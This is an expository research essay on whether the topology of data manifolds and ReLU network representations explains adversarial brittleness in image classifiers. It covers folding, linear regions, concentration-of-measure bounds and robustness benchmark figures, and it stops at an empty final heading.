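# Does the topology of data and representations explain why neural networks are brittle to adversarial inputs?

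## Adversarial examples, data manifolds and topology

An adversarial example is an input altered by a small, deliberately chosen amount so that a neural network misclassifies it. In the usual illustration, a network correctly labels a photograph of a dog, then labels it an airplane after an attacker changes the pixel values by amounts a person would barely notice. This happens even to networks that make very few mistakes on unaltered photographs. Researchers have known about the problem for more than a decade but still disagree about its cause. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, call the geometric reasons why adversarial examples persist "mysterious".

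Some explanations of why neural networks are brittle to adversarial inputs appeal to shape. If each image is treated as a point in space, a collection of images has a shape. The regions into which a network divides that space also have shapes, as do the patterns of activity that the images produce inside the network. Topology studies the features of a shape that survive bending and stretching, such as its number of pieces and holes. Researchers disagree about whether those features account for the brittleness, or whether the cause lies in distances, dimensions and curvature, or in something other than shape.

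### What counts as an attack

A classifier takes an input x, which for an image is a list of numbers, and gives each possible class c a probability p(c | x). Its answer is the class with the highest probability. Suppose the correct class is y and the network gets x right. An attack is then a search for a perturbation δ that meets two conditions:

p(c | x + δ) > p(y | x + δ) for some class c other than y, and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

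This means that the network now scores some wrong class above the right one, and that the size of the perturbation is at most ε, the perturbation budget. A norm measures that size. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number in the input, and the L2 norm is the perturbation's ordinary straight-line length.

CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each picture is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 coordinates. Each coordinate is a whole number from 0 to 255, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The customary limit on a perturbation is 8/255 in the L-infinity norm, so an attacker can change all 3,072 values at once, each by up to eight steps, or about 3% of the range. A value of 128, for example, can become anything from 120 to 136. If every value changes by the full eight steps, the straight-line length of the perturbation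 is 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74. By comparison, two random points in the cube of all such images are typically about 22.6 apart, based on the expected squared distance of 3,072/6 = 512 given by Salvatore and colleagues.

The most common attack, projected gradient descent, calculates whether raising or lowering each coordinate of the input would increase the network's error. It moves all the coordinates a small step in the direction that increases the error, cuts back any change that exceeds the allowed limit, and repeats. The main defence, adversarial training, uses the same procedure to attack each training image while the network is learning, and trains the network to label the attacked version correctly. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) uses ten attack steps of up to 2/255 each when training on CIFAR-10.

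Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly under every perturbation within a set size limit. Trying attacks cannot establish this share, because an attack can fail even when a successful perturbation exists. Published figures instead give the share of inputs still classified correctly under the strongest attacks tried, which is an upper bound on robust accuracy. Certificates, which prove that no perturbation within a stated radius changes the network's answer on a given input, provide a lower bound. The usual test is AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks, one of which needs only the network's outputs.

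### How brittle the best classifiers are

An ordinary network has essentially no robust accuracy at the usual perturbation budget. On the public leaderboard RobustBench, a WideResNet-28-10, a common design, with standard training classifies 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly and 0.0% of attacked ones.

Adversarial training has raised that figure considerably. An influential 2018 version of the method scores 44.04% on the leaderboard. In April 2026 the top entry scored 73.71% on attacked images and 93.68% on unaltered ones, after training with 300 million extra synthetic images. Huang and colleagues came close in February 2026, with 72.03% on attacked images and 95.13% on unaltered ones. The leaderboard's best network therefore misclassifies about 6% of test images when they are unaltered and about 26% when they are attacked.

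ImageNet is harder. It has 1,000 classes and larger photographs, and testers usually halve the budget to 4/255. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) surveyed 186 RobustBench models in July 2026 and found the top ImageNet entry at 62.12% robust accuracy and 78.80% accuracy on unaltered images. But the newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024, and results published elsewhere are higher. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained a network with a billion parameters on more than a billion images and reached 71.0% robust accuracy. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reported 71.54% under AutoAttack. By Bunzel's count, the best networks without hardening score 91.0% on unaltered ImageNet images and 99.5% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. Hardening lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The robust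 CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 averaged 7.6 points less on them than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

All these numbers depend on the perturbation budget and the attacker's skill. The network of Huang and colleagues that scores 72.03% at 8/255 scores 91.74% at 2/255. MeanSparse, a CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but attacks adapted to its design lowered that to 73.10%. Another entry fell from 71.28% to 64.20%. *Rethinking RobustBench* (2025) traces part of the recent gains to synthetic training images that closely resemble the test images. Training on as little as the most similar 1% of the synthetic set could give robustness comparable to training on all of it. If so, the best networks are somewhat less robust than their leaderboard scores suggest.

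### Decision regions and the data manifold

Every possible image of a given size is a point in a space whose coordinates are its pixel values. A classifier divides this space into decision regions, each containing all the inputs that get a particular label. The decision boundary is the surface where the label changes, and an adversarial example lies across it from a nearby, correctly classified input. The network labels every point, including the great majority that look like static to a person. Salvatore and colleagues also define a stricter set, the perceptual manifold of a class, which contains only the inputs that the network assigns to the class with high confidence, usually using a probability threshold of 0.9.

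Natural images fill very little of the space of possible images. Researchers usually assume that they lie on or near a data manifold, a surface of far fewer dimensions within that space, much as a crumpled sheet of paper in a room is still a two-dimensional sheet. *Topology of Deep Neural Networks* (Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim, 2020) gives handwritten digits as an example. All the ways of writing a 7 make up one piece of the manifold, all the ways of writing a 4 make up another, and a classifier has to tell ten such pieces apart. A handwritten 7 can vary in slant, thickness and proportion, but most random changes to its pixels produce something that is no longer handwriting.

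The ambient dimension is the number of input coordinates, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10. The intrinsic dimension is the number of directions in which the data actually vary. Salvatore and colleagues estimate it at about 20 for a CIFAR-10 class, using the distances between each image and its two nearest neighbours. The codimension is the difference between the two, here about 3,050. At a typical photograph, then, about 20 directions lead to other plausible photographs and about 3,050 lead off the manifold. For ImageNet pictures with 150,528 coordinates, the estimated intrinsic dimension is still roughly 20. These estimates are crude, because the nearest-neighbour method underestimates the dimension unless the sample is enormous, and a second measure, which counts the main directions of variance, gives about 10 for CIFAR-10. But an error of that size barely changes the codimension when the ambient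 dimension is in the thousands.

### ReLU layers

A neural network is a chain of layers. In the simplest kind, each layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights A and adds a list of numbers b. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) layer then replaces every negative result with zero, so it computes max(Ax + b, 0). Inputs that produce zeros at the same units throughout the network form a linear region, which is convex and has flat sides. Within each region, the whole network acts as a single affine map, meaning one matrix multiplication and one shift, as Beshkov (2025) sets out in *A Quotient Homology Theory of Representation in Neural Networks*. The maps on neighbouring regions agree where the regions meet, so the network is continuous. It need not be reversible, however, because its layers can fold input space, mapping separate parts of it onto the same place.

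### Topology and geometry

Stretching can turn a rubber disc into an oval, a crescent or a long thin strip. Topologists treat these shapes as equivalent because each deformation is continuous and has a continuous inverse. Such a deformation is called a homeomorphism. No homeomorphism turns the disc into a ring, which would require punching a hole, or into two separate discs, which would require cutting.

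Betti numbers quantify this difference. β₀ counts connected pieces, β₁ counts loops around a hole, and β₂ counts enclosed voids, such as the inside of a hollow ball. The disc has β₀ = 1 and β₁ = 0, the ring has β₀ = 1 and β₁ = 1, and the two discs have β₀ = 2 and β₁ = 0. A hollow sphere has β₀ = 1, β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 1. Naitzat and colleagues measure a shape's topological complexity by adding up its Betti numbers, which gives 1 for the disc and 2 for each of the other three shapes.

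Geometry covers properties that depend on distance, such as gaps, lengths, volumes and curvature. If the two discs move from a metre apart to a millimetre apart, their Betti numbers stay at 2 and 0, but a far smaller push now carries a point from one disc to the other. The perturbation budget is a distance, so robustness is a geometric quantity. Dimension is harder to classify as topological or geometric. The intrinsic dimension of a shape is a topological property, as Naitzat and colleagues note, since no homeomorphism turns a surface into a solid. Ambient dimension and codimension also depend on the space around the shape.

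Researchers have only a finite sample of points from the data manifold, and taken literally, a finite set of points has as many pieces as points and no holes. Persistent homology is a way to study the sample at every scale. Analysts join any two points closer together than a distance r, then fill in a triangle wherever three points are all joined to one another, a solid tetrahedron wherever four are, and so on in higher dimensions. They count the pieces and holes, then increase r and record when each feature appears and when it vanishes. For example, fifty points scattered around a ring start as fifty pieces. Once r exceeds the gaps between neighbours, the points form one piece with a loop, which lasts until r is large enough to bridge the hole. Analysts treat long-lived features as real and brief ones as noise.

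Because the method works from distances, stretching or squashing the data can change the result. Squashing the ring into a narrow oval leaves its Betti numbers unchanged, but the hole fills in at a much smaller r, so the loop has a shorter lifetime and may look like noise. Beshkov points out that the user has to choose how to measure distance, that the output responds to curvature and convexity as well as to holes, and that outliers and sparse sampling disturb it. This is a particular problem for neural networks, because their layers tend to increase the curvature of the data. When a persistent-homology measurement differs between two networks, the cause may be topology, geometry or both.

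Topological data analysis is widely used to study neural networks. *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera, 2023) sorts the research by what it studies: the network's wiring, its input and output spaces, its internal representations, and the course of its training. Claims about adversarial brittleness mostly concern the input space, with its data manifold and decision regions, and the internal representations, which are the lists of numbers a layer produces for each input.

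### The competing claims

The topological claim is that the pieces, holes and entanglements of the classes make a network brittle. A complicated data manifold might require a complicated decision boundary close to the data, or the network's internal representations might have a complicated topology of their own. If the claim is right, brittleness should rise and fall with quantities such as Betti numbers.

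A second claim is that networks are brittle because they fold input space. When ReLU layers map separate parts of input space onto the same place, they may bring images of different classes so close together inside the network that a small change to the input moves it from one class to the other.

The claim about high dimension is that tiny changes to thousands of coordinates add up, and that a region extending in nearly every direction passes close to nearly every point. Salvatore and colleagues defend a version in which a network's perceptual manifolds have far more dimensions than the corresponding classes of natural images.

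Others attribute adversarial examples to the curvature of the decision boundary. Where the boundary bends towards the data, an input can be far from it in most directions but very close in a few.

The main rival to all of these explanations is the theory that networks have learned to rely on patterns that predict the label in ordinary images but that a small perturbation can erase or reverse. Salvatore and colleagues, listing earlier theories, call these patterns predictive but non-robust features.

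### What an explanation would have to show

A property that explains brittleness must be present in brittle networks. This requirement is weak because brittle networks have many properties, most of them harmless, so the property should also be absent, or at least weaker, in robust networks. RobustBench lists one WideResNet-28-10 with a robust accuracy of 0.0% and another with 67.73%. Both have the same depth and width and are tested on the same images, so none of these factors can explain the gap.

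Finally, changing the property has to change robustness. Adversarial training alters a network in many ways at once, so a property that differs between the brittle network and the robust one may be a by-product of the training. To test this, an experimenter has to change the property while keeping everything else as constant as possible, then attack the network again.

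## How ReLU layers fold and merge inputs

### Folding a line

Two ReLU units can fold a line in half. One computes ReLU(x) and the other computes ReLU(−x). Adding them gives the absolute value:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The absolute value function maps both 3 and −3 to 3, so it folds the number line at zero and lays the negative half over the positive half. Applying it to both coordinates of a plane folds the plane along both axes and stacks its four quadrants.

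The idea that ReLU layers fold their input comes from research on why deep networks can compute more complicated functions than shallow ones. Pascanu, Montúfar and Bengio (2013), in *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks*, observed that a ReLU layer can send several regions of input space to equivalent activations. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, described this as folding. Whatever the later layers compute on the folded space applies to every region that was folded together, so a single boundary late in the network can appear in many places in input space. The folds can run in any direction, and a layer can stretch the space while folding it.

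The tent map does both. On inputs from 0 to 1 it computes

T(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 1/2).

The output rises from 0 to 1 at the midpoint and falls back to 0, so the map folds the interval in half and stretches each half to the full length. Feeding the output into a second copy of the map gives two tents, made of four straight pieces with slopes of 4 and −4. After k layers there are 2^k pieces, each with a slope of 2^k or −2^k. With ten layers, the input 0 stays at 0, while the input 1/1024 doubles ten times and reaches 1.

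Suppose a classifier answers A when the final value is above 1/2 and B otherwise. The decision region for A is then 512 separate intervals, and every input between 0 and 1 is within 1/2048 of a decision boundary. The whole network has twenty ReLU units. A single hidden layer with the same number of units can divide a line into at most 21 pieces, by the formula Montúfar and colleagues give for shallow networks.

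This network is heavily folded, its decision regions have hundreds of pieces, and it is extremely brittle, which fits the folding claim. But it also stretches short intervals by a factor of 1,024, so this example alone can't show whether the folding or the stretching makes it brittle.

### How merging changes topology

A map is injective if it never sends two different inputs to the same output. Beshkov proved that a ReLU network acting on a compact (closed and bounded) manifold is a homeomorphism onto its image exactly when it is injective, because the network is continuous and a continuous injective map on a compact space has a continuous inverse. A network therefore cannot cut the data manifold and can change its topology only by gluing points together, for instance by joining the two ends of a strip into a ring. Gluing does not always alter the Betti numbers, though. ReLU(x) maps the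 interval from −1 to 1 onto the interval from 0 to 1 by sending every negative point to 0, and the result is still one piece without holes.

A ReLU network can fail to be injective in two ways. Its affine map on a single linear region may have low rank and flatten that region into fewer dimensions, as ReLU(x) does when it sends the negative half-line to 0. The images of two different linear regions may also overlap, as they do for |x|. Beshkov shows that a single ReLU layer never produces overlaps, because the pattern of zeros in its output identifies the region the input came from. For example, the pair of units ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) only bends the line into a right angle, and the two arms merge when the next layer adds the two outputs to give |x|.

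Either kind of merging can solve the XOR problem, in which the points (0,0) and (1,1) belong to class A, (1,0) and (0,1) belong to class B, and no straight line separates the classes. Beshkov solves it by low rank with one layer of two units, which compute ReLU(v − u − 0.5) and ReLU(u − v − 0.5) for an input (u, v). Both points of class A lie in a band where both units output zero, so the layer maps the whole band to a single point.

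The overlap solution needs two layers. The first has four units:

- ReLU(2u + v − 0.5) and ReLU(u + 2v − 0.5)
- ReLU(2.5 − 2u − v) and ReLU(2.5 − u − 2v)

The second layer subtracts the second member of each pair from the first and applies ReLU again. The points (0,0) and (1,1) now lie in different linear regions, but the network still maps them to the same point.

| Input | Class | Output of the low-rank network | Output of the overlap network |
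|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | A | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1,1) | A | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1,0) | B | (0, 0.5) | (1, 0) |
| (0,1) | B | (0.5, 0) | (0, 1) |

A straight line separates the classes in both output columns. Suppose the cut-off on the sum of the two outputs is just above 0 for the low-rank network and 0.5 for the overlap network. Then no change to the input shorter than about 0.35 in the L2 norm alters either network's classification, so the choice of route makes no difference to robustness here. The limit for any classifier is 0.5, since neighbouring points of opposite class are 1 apart.

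Beshkov also gives a way to calculate the topology of a representation from the overlaps alone. Write M for the data manifold, Φ for the network and M/O for the manifold after gluing together all the points that overlap. If M meets every linear region in a convex set, then

H_k(Φ(M)) ≅ H_k(M/O) for every k.

H_k is the homology group whose rank is the Betti number β_k, so the representation has the same Betti numbers as the glued manifold. Low rank can safely be ignored when the pieces are convex, because flattening a convex piece neither creates nor destroys a hole, whereas flattening a ring onto a line destroys one. Taken literally, the convexity condition excludes every curved manifold, because even a short arc of a circle is not convex. A weaker condition also works. It requires each set of points that the network flattens into a single point to be contractible, meaning that the set can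 shrink to a point within itself.

In one test, Beshkov trained small networks to bend a line segment into various curves. One curve had ends that came close together without touching. Persistent homology indicated a loop, while the overlap calculation correctly showed none. The near miss still matters for robustness, because an attacker only needs two places to be close enough to move an input from one to the other. In another test, networks learned to separate four nested spheres of alternating class. Training reduced the volume of the overlapping regions but increased their number for two- and three-dimensional spheres. Beshkov did not test any of these networks against adversarial attacks.

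Narrow layers readily merge inputs. Puthawala, Kothari and colleagues (2021), in *Globally Injective ReLU Networks*, proved that a ReLU layer taking n-dimensional inputs needs at least 2n units to keep them all distinct. For n = 1, the pair ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) meets this minimum. Layers with random Gaussian weights need more units. When n is large, such a layer almost certainly merges some inputs if it has 3.3 or fewer units per input dimension, and almost certainly merges none if it has 10.5 or more. Beshkov and Einevoll (2024), in *A rank decomposition for the topological classification of neural representations*, sampled random layers of various sizes and found a similar pattern. Narrow layers contained regions of low rank that could destroy topology, while wide layers tended to preserve it.

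A theorem by Puthawala and colleagues implies that a fully connected first layer for CIFAR-10 would need 6,144 units to keep all points in the input space distinct, including those with negative coordinates. Pixel values are never negative, so a layer of 3,072 units can pass real images through unchanged.

### Measuring folds in trained networks

Lewandowski, Eghbalzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *On Space Folds of ReLU Neural Networks*, proposed a number for how much a network folds the space between two inputs. They walk in a straight line from one input to the other and record at each step which hidden units are active, as a string of ones and zeros. The Hamming distance between two strings is the number of positions in which they differ. If π₁, …, πₙ are the strings along the walk, the folding measure is

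χ = 1 − (largest Hamming distance of any πᵢ from π₁) / (sum of the Hamming distances between successive strings).

If no unit switches back, the two quantities are equal and χ is 0. If units keep switching back and forth, the total grows while the largest distance does not, and χ approaches 1. For a walk through the strings 000, 111 and 001, the largest distance from the start is 3 and the total is 3 + 2 = 5, so χ is 0.4. Walking the same path backwards gives 0.6. χ is always 0 for a network with one hidden layer, because a straight line crosses each unit's boundary at most once.

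Lewandowski and colleagues applied the measure to networks trained on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. Each network had 60 hidden units, arranged in anything from two layers of 30 to ten layers of 6. Among networks that reached high accuracy, folding increased with depth, with a correlation of 0.987, though this figure comes from a handful of architectures and the one random seed on which the networks performed best. Networks that trained badly folded much less. The researchers suggest that folding helps a network to generalise, but the comparison doesn't rule out that folding and accuracy both result from successful training. In networks ten times as wide, the amount of folding barely changed, but the share of paths with any folding rose from 35% to 97% with two layers and from 44% to 99% with three.

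The paper does not test adversarial robustness, and it lists the path between an image and its adversarial version as future work. The sequel, *The Space Between* (Lewandowski, Heinzl and colleagues, 2025), extends the measure to other activation functions but also leaves adversarial attacks to future work. It proposes an untested training penalty that rewards folding. If folding makes networks brittle, training with this penalty should make them more vulnerable to attack, so trying it could also test the folding claim.

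One limitation of the measure is that it counts switches and ignores distances. The ten-layer tent network scores about 0.99 on the walk from 0 to 1, and it would score the same if every layer folded without stretching. A straight line scores 0 even if it is steep.

### Linear regions near the data

In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) estimated the density of boundaries between linear regions around each input. They placed points a small, fixed distance from the input, in both directions along a set of perpendicular lines, and passed them through the network. They then counted the units that were active at some of these points and inactive at others, and called this count local complexity.

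They then kept training networks long after test accuracy had leveled off. Local complexity around the data fell, rose and fell again. During the final fall, the region boundaries moved away from the data and gathered near the decision boundary, and the networks began to resist projected gradient descent attacks. A ResNet18, a common image classifier, started to resist attacks on CIFAR-10 after about 10,000 training steps. After 200,000 steps, it was almost as accurate on attacked images as on unaltered ones, without adversarial training.

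This result is hard to reconcile with the 0.0% robust accuracy of the ordinary WideResNet on RobustBench. Batch normalisation, a rescaling step in most standard image classifiers, including the WideResNet, may explain part of the difference. Humayun and colleagues left it out of their ResNet18 and report that the late improvement does not occur with it. Their attack may also have overstated robustness. On CIFAR-10 they used only ten steps of projected gradient descent, which has very little slope to follow when a network is almost flat around the data.

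Patel and Montúfar (2025), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, tried to explain the link mathematically. They define local complexity as the average density of region boundaries around the data when the network's biases receive a little random noise. They define total variation as the average steepness of the network's output at the data points. Leaving out correction terms that are often small, their main inequality is

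total variation ≤ (constant) × (largest stretch by the later layers) × (local complexity).

Few region boundaries near the data therefore imply a gentle slope there, provided that the later layers do not stretch their inputs much. This condition is needed because a last layer that multiplies everything by 1,024 makes the output 1,024 times as steep without adding any region boundaries.

The step from gentle slopes to robustness is even weaker. Patel and Montúfar prove that low total variation rules out adversarial examples, but only for networks with one input. Along a line, the output must slope enough between two points to change sign, and an average over the line includes that slope. In thousands of dimensions, an average over data points can miss a steep drop just beside one of them. For larger networks, they argue that small gradients make adversarial examples harder for first-order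 attacks to find, but this does not mean that none exist. In a small experiment with 1,000 MNIST images, total variation and local complexity fell late in training as robustness rose. Patel and Montúfar caution that the relationship can be more complicated in other settings.

The newest work, *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026), uses a stronger attack and tries an intervention. It studies massive activations, a few hidden values that grow to many times the size of the rest. The distance from a hidden representation x to the boundary of a unit with weights w and bias b is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖. If one coordinate of x is very large and the units give it enough weight, x is far from all their boundaries. In several kinds of network, massive activations appeared together with a drop in local complexity and resistance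 to AutoAttack. The attack budgets were small, such as 0.03 on MNIST, where attacks usually allow 0.3.

Fahradyan and colleagues then set the largest activations to zero. In a small vision transformer, removing the top four raised local complexity from 47.6 to 62.0 and lowered the share of answers that stayed the same under attack from 39.8% to 21.9%. Removing four random activations changed almost nothing. But removing the top four also cut accuracy on unaltered images from 71.9% to 59.4%. In a small language model, the same operation reduced accuracy from 63.5% to 26.0% and left only 2.0% of answers unchanged under attack. Damage this severe could make a network unstable for many reasons, so the experiment does not show that the density of linear regions is the cause.

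### From folding to brittleness

Folding alone never moves two inputs further apart, because the difference between |u| and |v| is at most the difference between u and v for any numbers u and v. ReLU has the same property. *Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks* (Behrmann, Dittmer and colleagues, 2018) proves a related result for a linear region, where the network applies a single affine map. The zeros that ReLU introduces cannot increase the largest factor by which that map stretches any direction. The stretching comes from the weights, and a layer ReLU(Wx + b) can multiply a distance by at most ‖W‖, the largest factor by which W stretches any vector.

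A steep linear map stretches without folding. The function 1024x takes 0 to 0 and 1/1024 to 1, as the tent network does. It is injective, preserves topology and has a single linear region.

Steepness matters relative to the margin, the amount by which the correct class's output exceeds the next highest, because multiplying all of a classifier's outputs by 1,024 makes it steeper without changing any label. If the margin is m and no nearby change reduces it faster than K per unit of distance, an attacker needs a perturbation of at least m/K. Folding can lower this ratio by shrinking m. Suppose a network folds the interval from 0 to 1 in half ten times without stretching it. The slope is 1 or −1 everywhere, but the outputs span only 1/1024. A cut-off in the middle of that range gives the same 512 intervals as the tent network, and a final layer has to magnify the differences between outputs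 for the classifier to give confident answers.

Two points are enough to show how folding could harm a real classifier. If class A is at −1 and class B is at 1.01, the fold |x| moves them to 1 and 1.01, and the best cut-off between them is 1.005. Pushing A just over 0.005 to the left, past −1.005, then changes its label, although B is 2.01 away in the input. The next layer also needs a slope of 100 to output 0 for one point and 1 for the other. Without the fold, a cut-off at 0.005 would tolerate a push of almost 1.005 from either point.

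The harm therefore depends on what the network merges. Merging inputs of the same class does no harm and lets the network ignore differences between them. Behrmann and colleagues describe insensitivity to large changes as the opposite, or dual, of adversarial sensitivity, though it can also be a fault. They altered an image of a 3 to look like a 6 and then like a 4 without changing any output of a network's first layer. A network that exactly merges inputs of different classes gets some of them wrong even without an attack. Brittleness comes from almost merging inputs of different classes, and how close those inputs end up is a question of geometry.

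A network can also be just as brittle without merging any inputs. We can add one unit per pixel to each hidden layer of any brittle image classifier to carry the pixel's value forward, and give these units zero weight in every other computation. ReLU doesn't change the pixel values because they are never negative. Each hidden layer then contains a full copy of the image, so the map from images to activations is injective and preserves the topology of the data manifold. The classifier still gives every image the same label as before, so it has the same adversarial examples. The topology of a whole representation therefore cannot determine robustness, because adding units that the classifier ignores can change the topology without changing the robustness.

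The topology of the classes does not determine robustness either. Suppose two compact classes A and B do not touch, and let g be the smallest distance between a point of A and a point of B. Suppose also that a classifier gives each input the label of the nearer class. If a point x of A is perturbed by δ with ‖δ‖ < g/2, then x + δ is at most ‖δ‖ from A and at least g − ‖δ‖ from B, so it is still nearer to A and its label stays the same. This argument works in any norm and does not depend on the classes' Betti numbers, so the classes can be linked rings, nested spheres or thousands of scattered pieces.

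A ReLU network can approximate this rule arbitrarily closely. Let f(x) = d(x, B) − d(x, A), where d is the distance to a class. This function is at least g on A and at most −g on B, and a perturbation δ changes it by at most 2‖δ‖. It is therefore continuous, and ReLU networks can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded region. If the classes are finite sets of points and the norm is L-infinity, f is piecewise linear and some ReLU network computes it exactly.

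Topology alone neither forces brittleness nor rules it out. Splitting the classes into many pieces does force them close together when space is short, as it is for the 512 intervals of the tent network, but high-dimensional space has far more room. The cube of CIFAR-10 images has 2^3,072 corners, each at an L-infinity distance of 1 from every other. However the corners are labeled, rounding each coordinate to 0 or 1 recovers the right corner after any change smaller than 0.5 per coordinate, about sixteen times the usual perturbation budget. Two solid balls far apart have the simplest topology that two classes can have, but a classifier whose boundary passes very close to one of them is brittle even if it makes no mistakes on either ball.

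### Limits of width and depth

A defender of the topological claim can reply that the nearest-class rule might require an enormous network. Real networks have a fixed size, and perhaps one of limited width or depth can separate tangled classes only with steep maps. Topology would then matter indirectly, by using up the network's capacity.

A network's size limits the shapes its decision regions can take. Montúfar and colleagues note that a ReLU network with N hidden units has at most 2^N linear regions. Each linear region is convex, so with two classes it can contribute at most one piece to a decision region, and no decision region can have more than 2^N pieces. This limit is loose, since 60 hidden units already allow more than 10^18 pieces. Depth makes a bigger practical difference. A single hidden layer would need at least 1,023 units to reproduce the 1,024 label changes that the tent network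 produces with twenty units spread over ten layers.

Width also restricts the shape of decision regions. If the first layer has fewer units than there are input coordinates, its weight matrix sends some direction to zero, so the network gives the same answer all along any line in that direction. Every decision region then extends to infinity. Suppose one class is a disc in the plane and the other is a ring around it. A network with a single unit in its first layer must give every point in the disc the same label as a whole line through that point, which crosses the ring. It will therefore misclassify some points, however many layers follow.

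These results determine whether a network can form a given shape at all. The defenders also need a proof that a network of a certain size can form the shape only with slopes that are large relative to its margins. Limits on the weights give them a partial argument. The two layers that compute |x| each have a weight matrix with a norm of √2, so multiplying the norms gives a bound of 2 on a map whose true slope is 1. If both matrices are scaled down to a norm of 1, as some robust training methods require, the fold halves every distance it would otherwise preserve. Ten such folds shrink both the distances and the margins by a factor of 1,024. Lewandowski and colleagues cite earlier work showing that ReLU networks with limits on their norms are less expressive than unconstrained ones.

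*The Cost of Robustness* (2025) addresses the question of size more directly by studying how many parameters a ReLU network needs to memorise a set of points together with a ball around each one. Part of its construction achieves robustness by merging inputs. It starts from data spaced so widely that no cell of a unit grid contains two points with different labels. A step called Flatten then maps each cell to a single value, so any ball within one cell also collapses to that value, and perturbations inside the ball have no effect. The abrupt changes happen between cells, away from those balls. This step depends on the spacing of the points and the size of the balls, not on the Betti numbers of the classes.

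## What theorems about high dimension prove

### Concentration of measure

Most points in the cube of images are close to any boundary that cuts the cube in half, even though high-dimensional space has room to keep classes far apart. For example, a plane can split the cube into a darker half, where the n coordinates add up to less than n/2, and a brighter half. The coordinates of a random image add up to n/2, give or take about √(n/12). The image's L2 distance from the plane is that difference divided by √n, so it is typically about 0.29, whatever n is. About 99.95% of images lie within 1 of the plane, while two random images of CIFAR-10 size are about 22.6 apart.

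In many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies near any set that holds a sizeable share of the volume, whatever the set's shape. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. If a classifier gives one label to half of such a space and other labels to the rest, almost every point is close to a point with a different label.

### A bound for every classifier

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, turned this into a theorem about classifiers on the cube. Let U be the peak density of a class, on a scale where a class spread evenly over the whole cube has U = 1. Take any classifier that gives the class at most half of the cube, and draw a random member x of the class. With probability at least

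1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε),

the classifier either mislabels x or has an adversarial example within L2 distance ε of it. The original paper prints exp(−2πε²), a typo that Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, corrected from its proof.

The proof compares the cube with a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve in many dimensions. Applying the bell curve's cumulative distribution function to each coordinate of a Gaussian vector gives a uniformly random point in the cube, and this map shrinks every distance by a factor of at least √(2π), about 2.5. Among sets of equal Gaussian probability, half-spaces gain the least probability when expanded by a fixed distance. The points outside the class's decision region fill at least half the cube, so the points within ε of them fill all but at most exp(−πε²)/(2πε) of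 it. Only the remaining points are safe from perturbations of size up to ε. If the class has peak density U, the fraction of its members that are safe is at most U times the volume of those remaining points.

For U = 1 and ε = 1, the subtracted term is 0.0432/6.283, or about 0.0069, so at least 99.3% of the class is mislabeled or vulnerable. But at least half of the class is mislabeled even without an attack, because the class is spread over the whole cube and its decision region covers at most half of it. If two classes each fill one half of the cube, U = 2 and a perfect classifier exists, but even that classifier has adversarial examples within distance 1 for at least 98.6% of inputs.

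The theorem is much weaker for the L-infinity norm. A classifier that depends only on whether the first coordinate exceeds 1/2 is vulnerable everywhere to L2 perturbations just over 0.5. But an attacker who can change each coordinate by at most 8/255 succeeds only when the first coordinate is within 8/255 of the cut-off, which holds in about 6% of the cube. Shafahi and colleagues note that sets defined by such a cut-off nearly match their bound for the L-infinity norm, so a better proof could not improve the bound much.

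### Theorems that start from existing errors

Shafahi and colleagues count a perturbed input as adversarial if the classifier assigns it a label different from the original input's class, even if the perturbation has changed the input's true class. When two classes fill the two halves of the cube, every adversarial example for a perfect classifier is an input whose true class has changed.

In *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) count a perturbed input as adversarial only if the classifier's label is wrong for the perturbed input itself. Under this definition, a perfect classifier has no adversarial examples, so their theorem assumes a classifier that already makes some errors. Let α(b) be the largest share of inputs that can lie further than b from a set containing at least half of all inputs. If the error rate is above α(b), more than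 half of all inputs lie within b of an error.

To see why, suppose that at least half of the inputs were further than b from every error. All but a share α(b) of inputs would then lie within b of that half. Errors make up more than α(b) of inputs, so at least one error would also lie within b of that half, which contradicts the supposition. More than half of the inputs therefore lie within b of an error, and a further budget b₂ brings all but a share α(b₂) of inputs within reach of one.

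For inputs spread evenly over the cube, α(1) is at most 0.0069. If a classifier has an error rate of 1%, more than half of all inputs are therefore within distance 1 of a misclassified input, and at least 99.3% are within distance 2. The same argument works for many other distributions, including Gaussians and the uniform distribution on a sphere. It also works for any distribution with independent coordinates if distance is the number of coordinates changed.

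As Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues point out, the two definitions of an adversarial example nearly agree in practice, because good classifiers are usually right and a small perturbation rarely changes what a photograph shows. The theorems still differ in what they could explain. In theorems like Mahloujifar's, brittleness follows from ordinary errors, so reducing the error rate would help, though slowly. Under the bound of Shafahi and colleagues, reducing the error rate would not help, but that bound depends on U.

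### How the bound becomes empty

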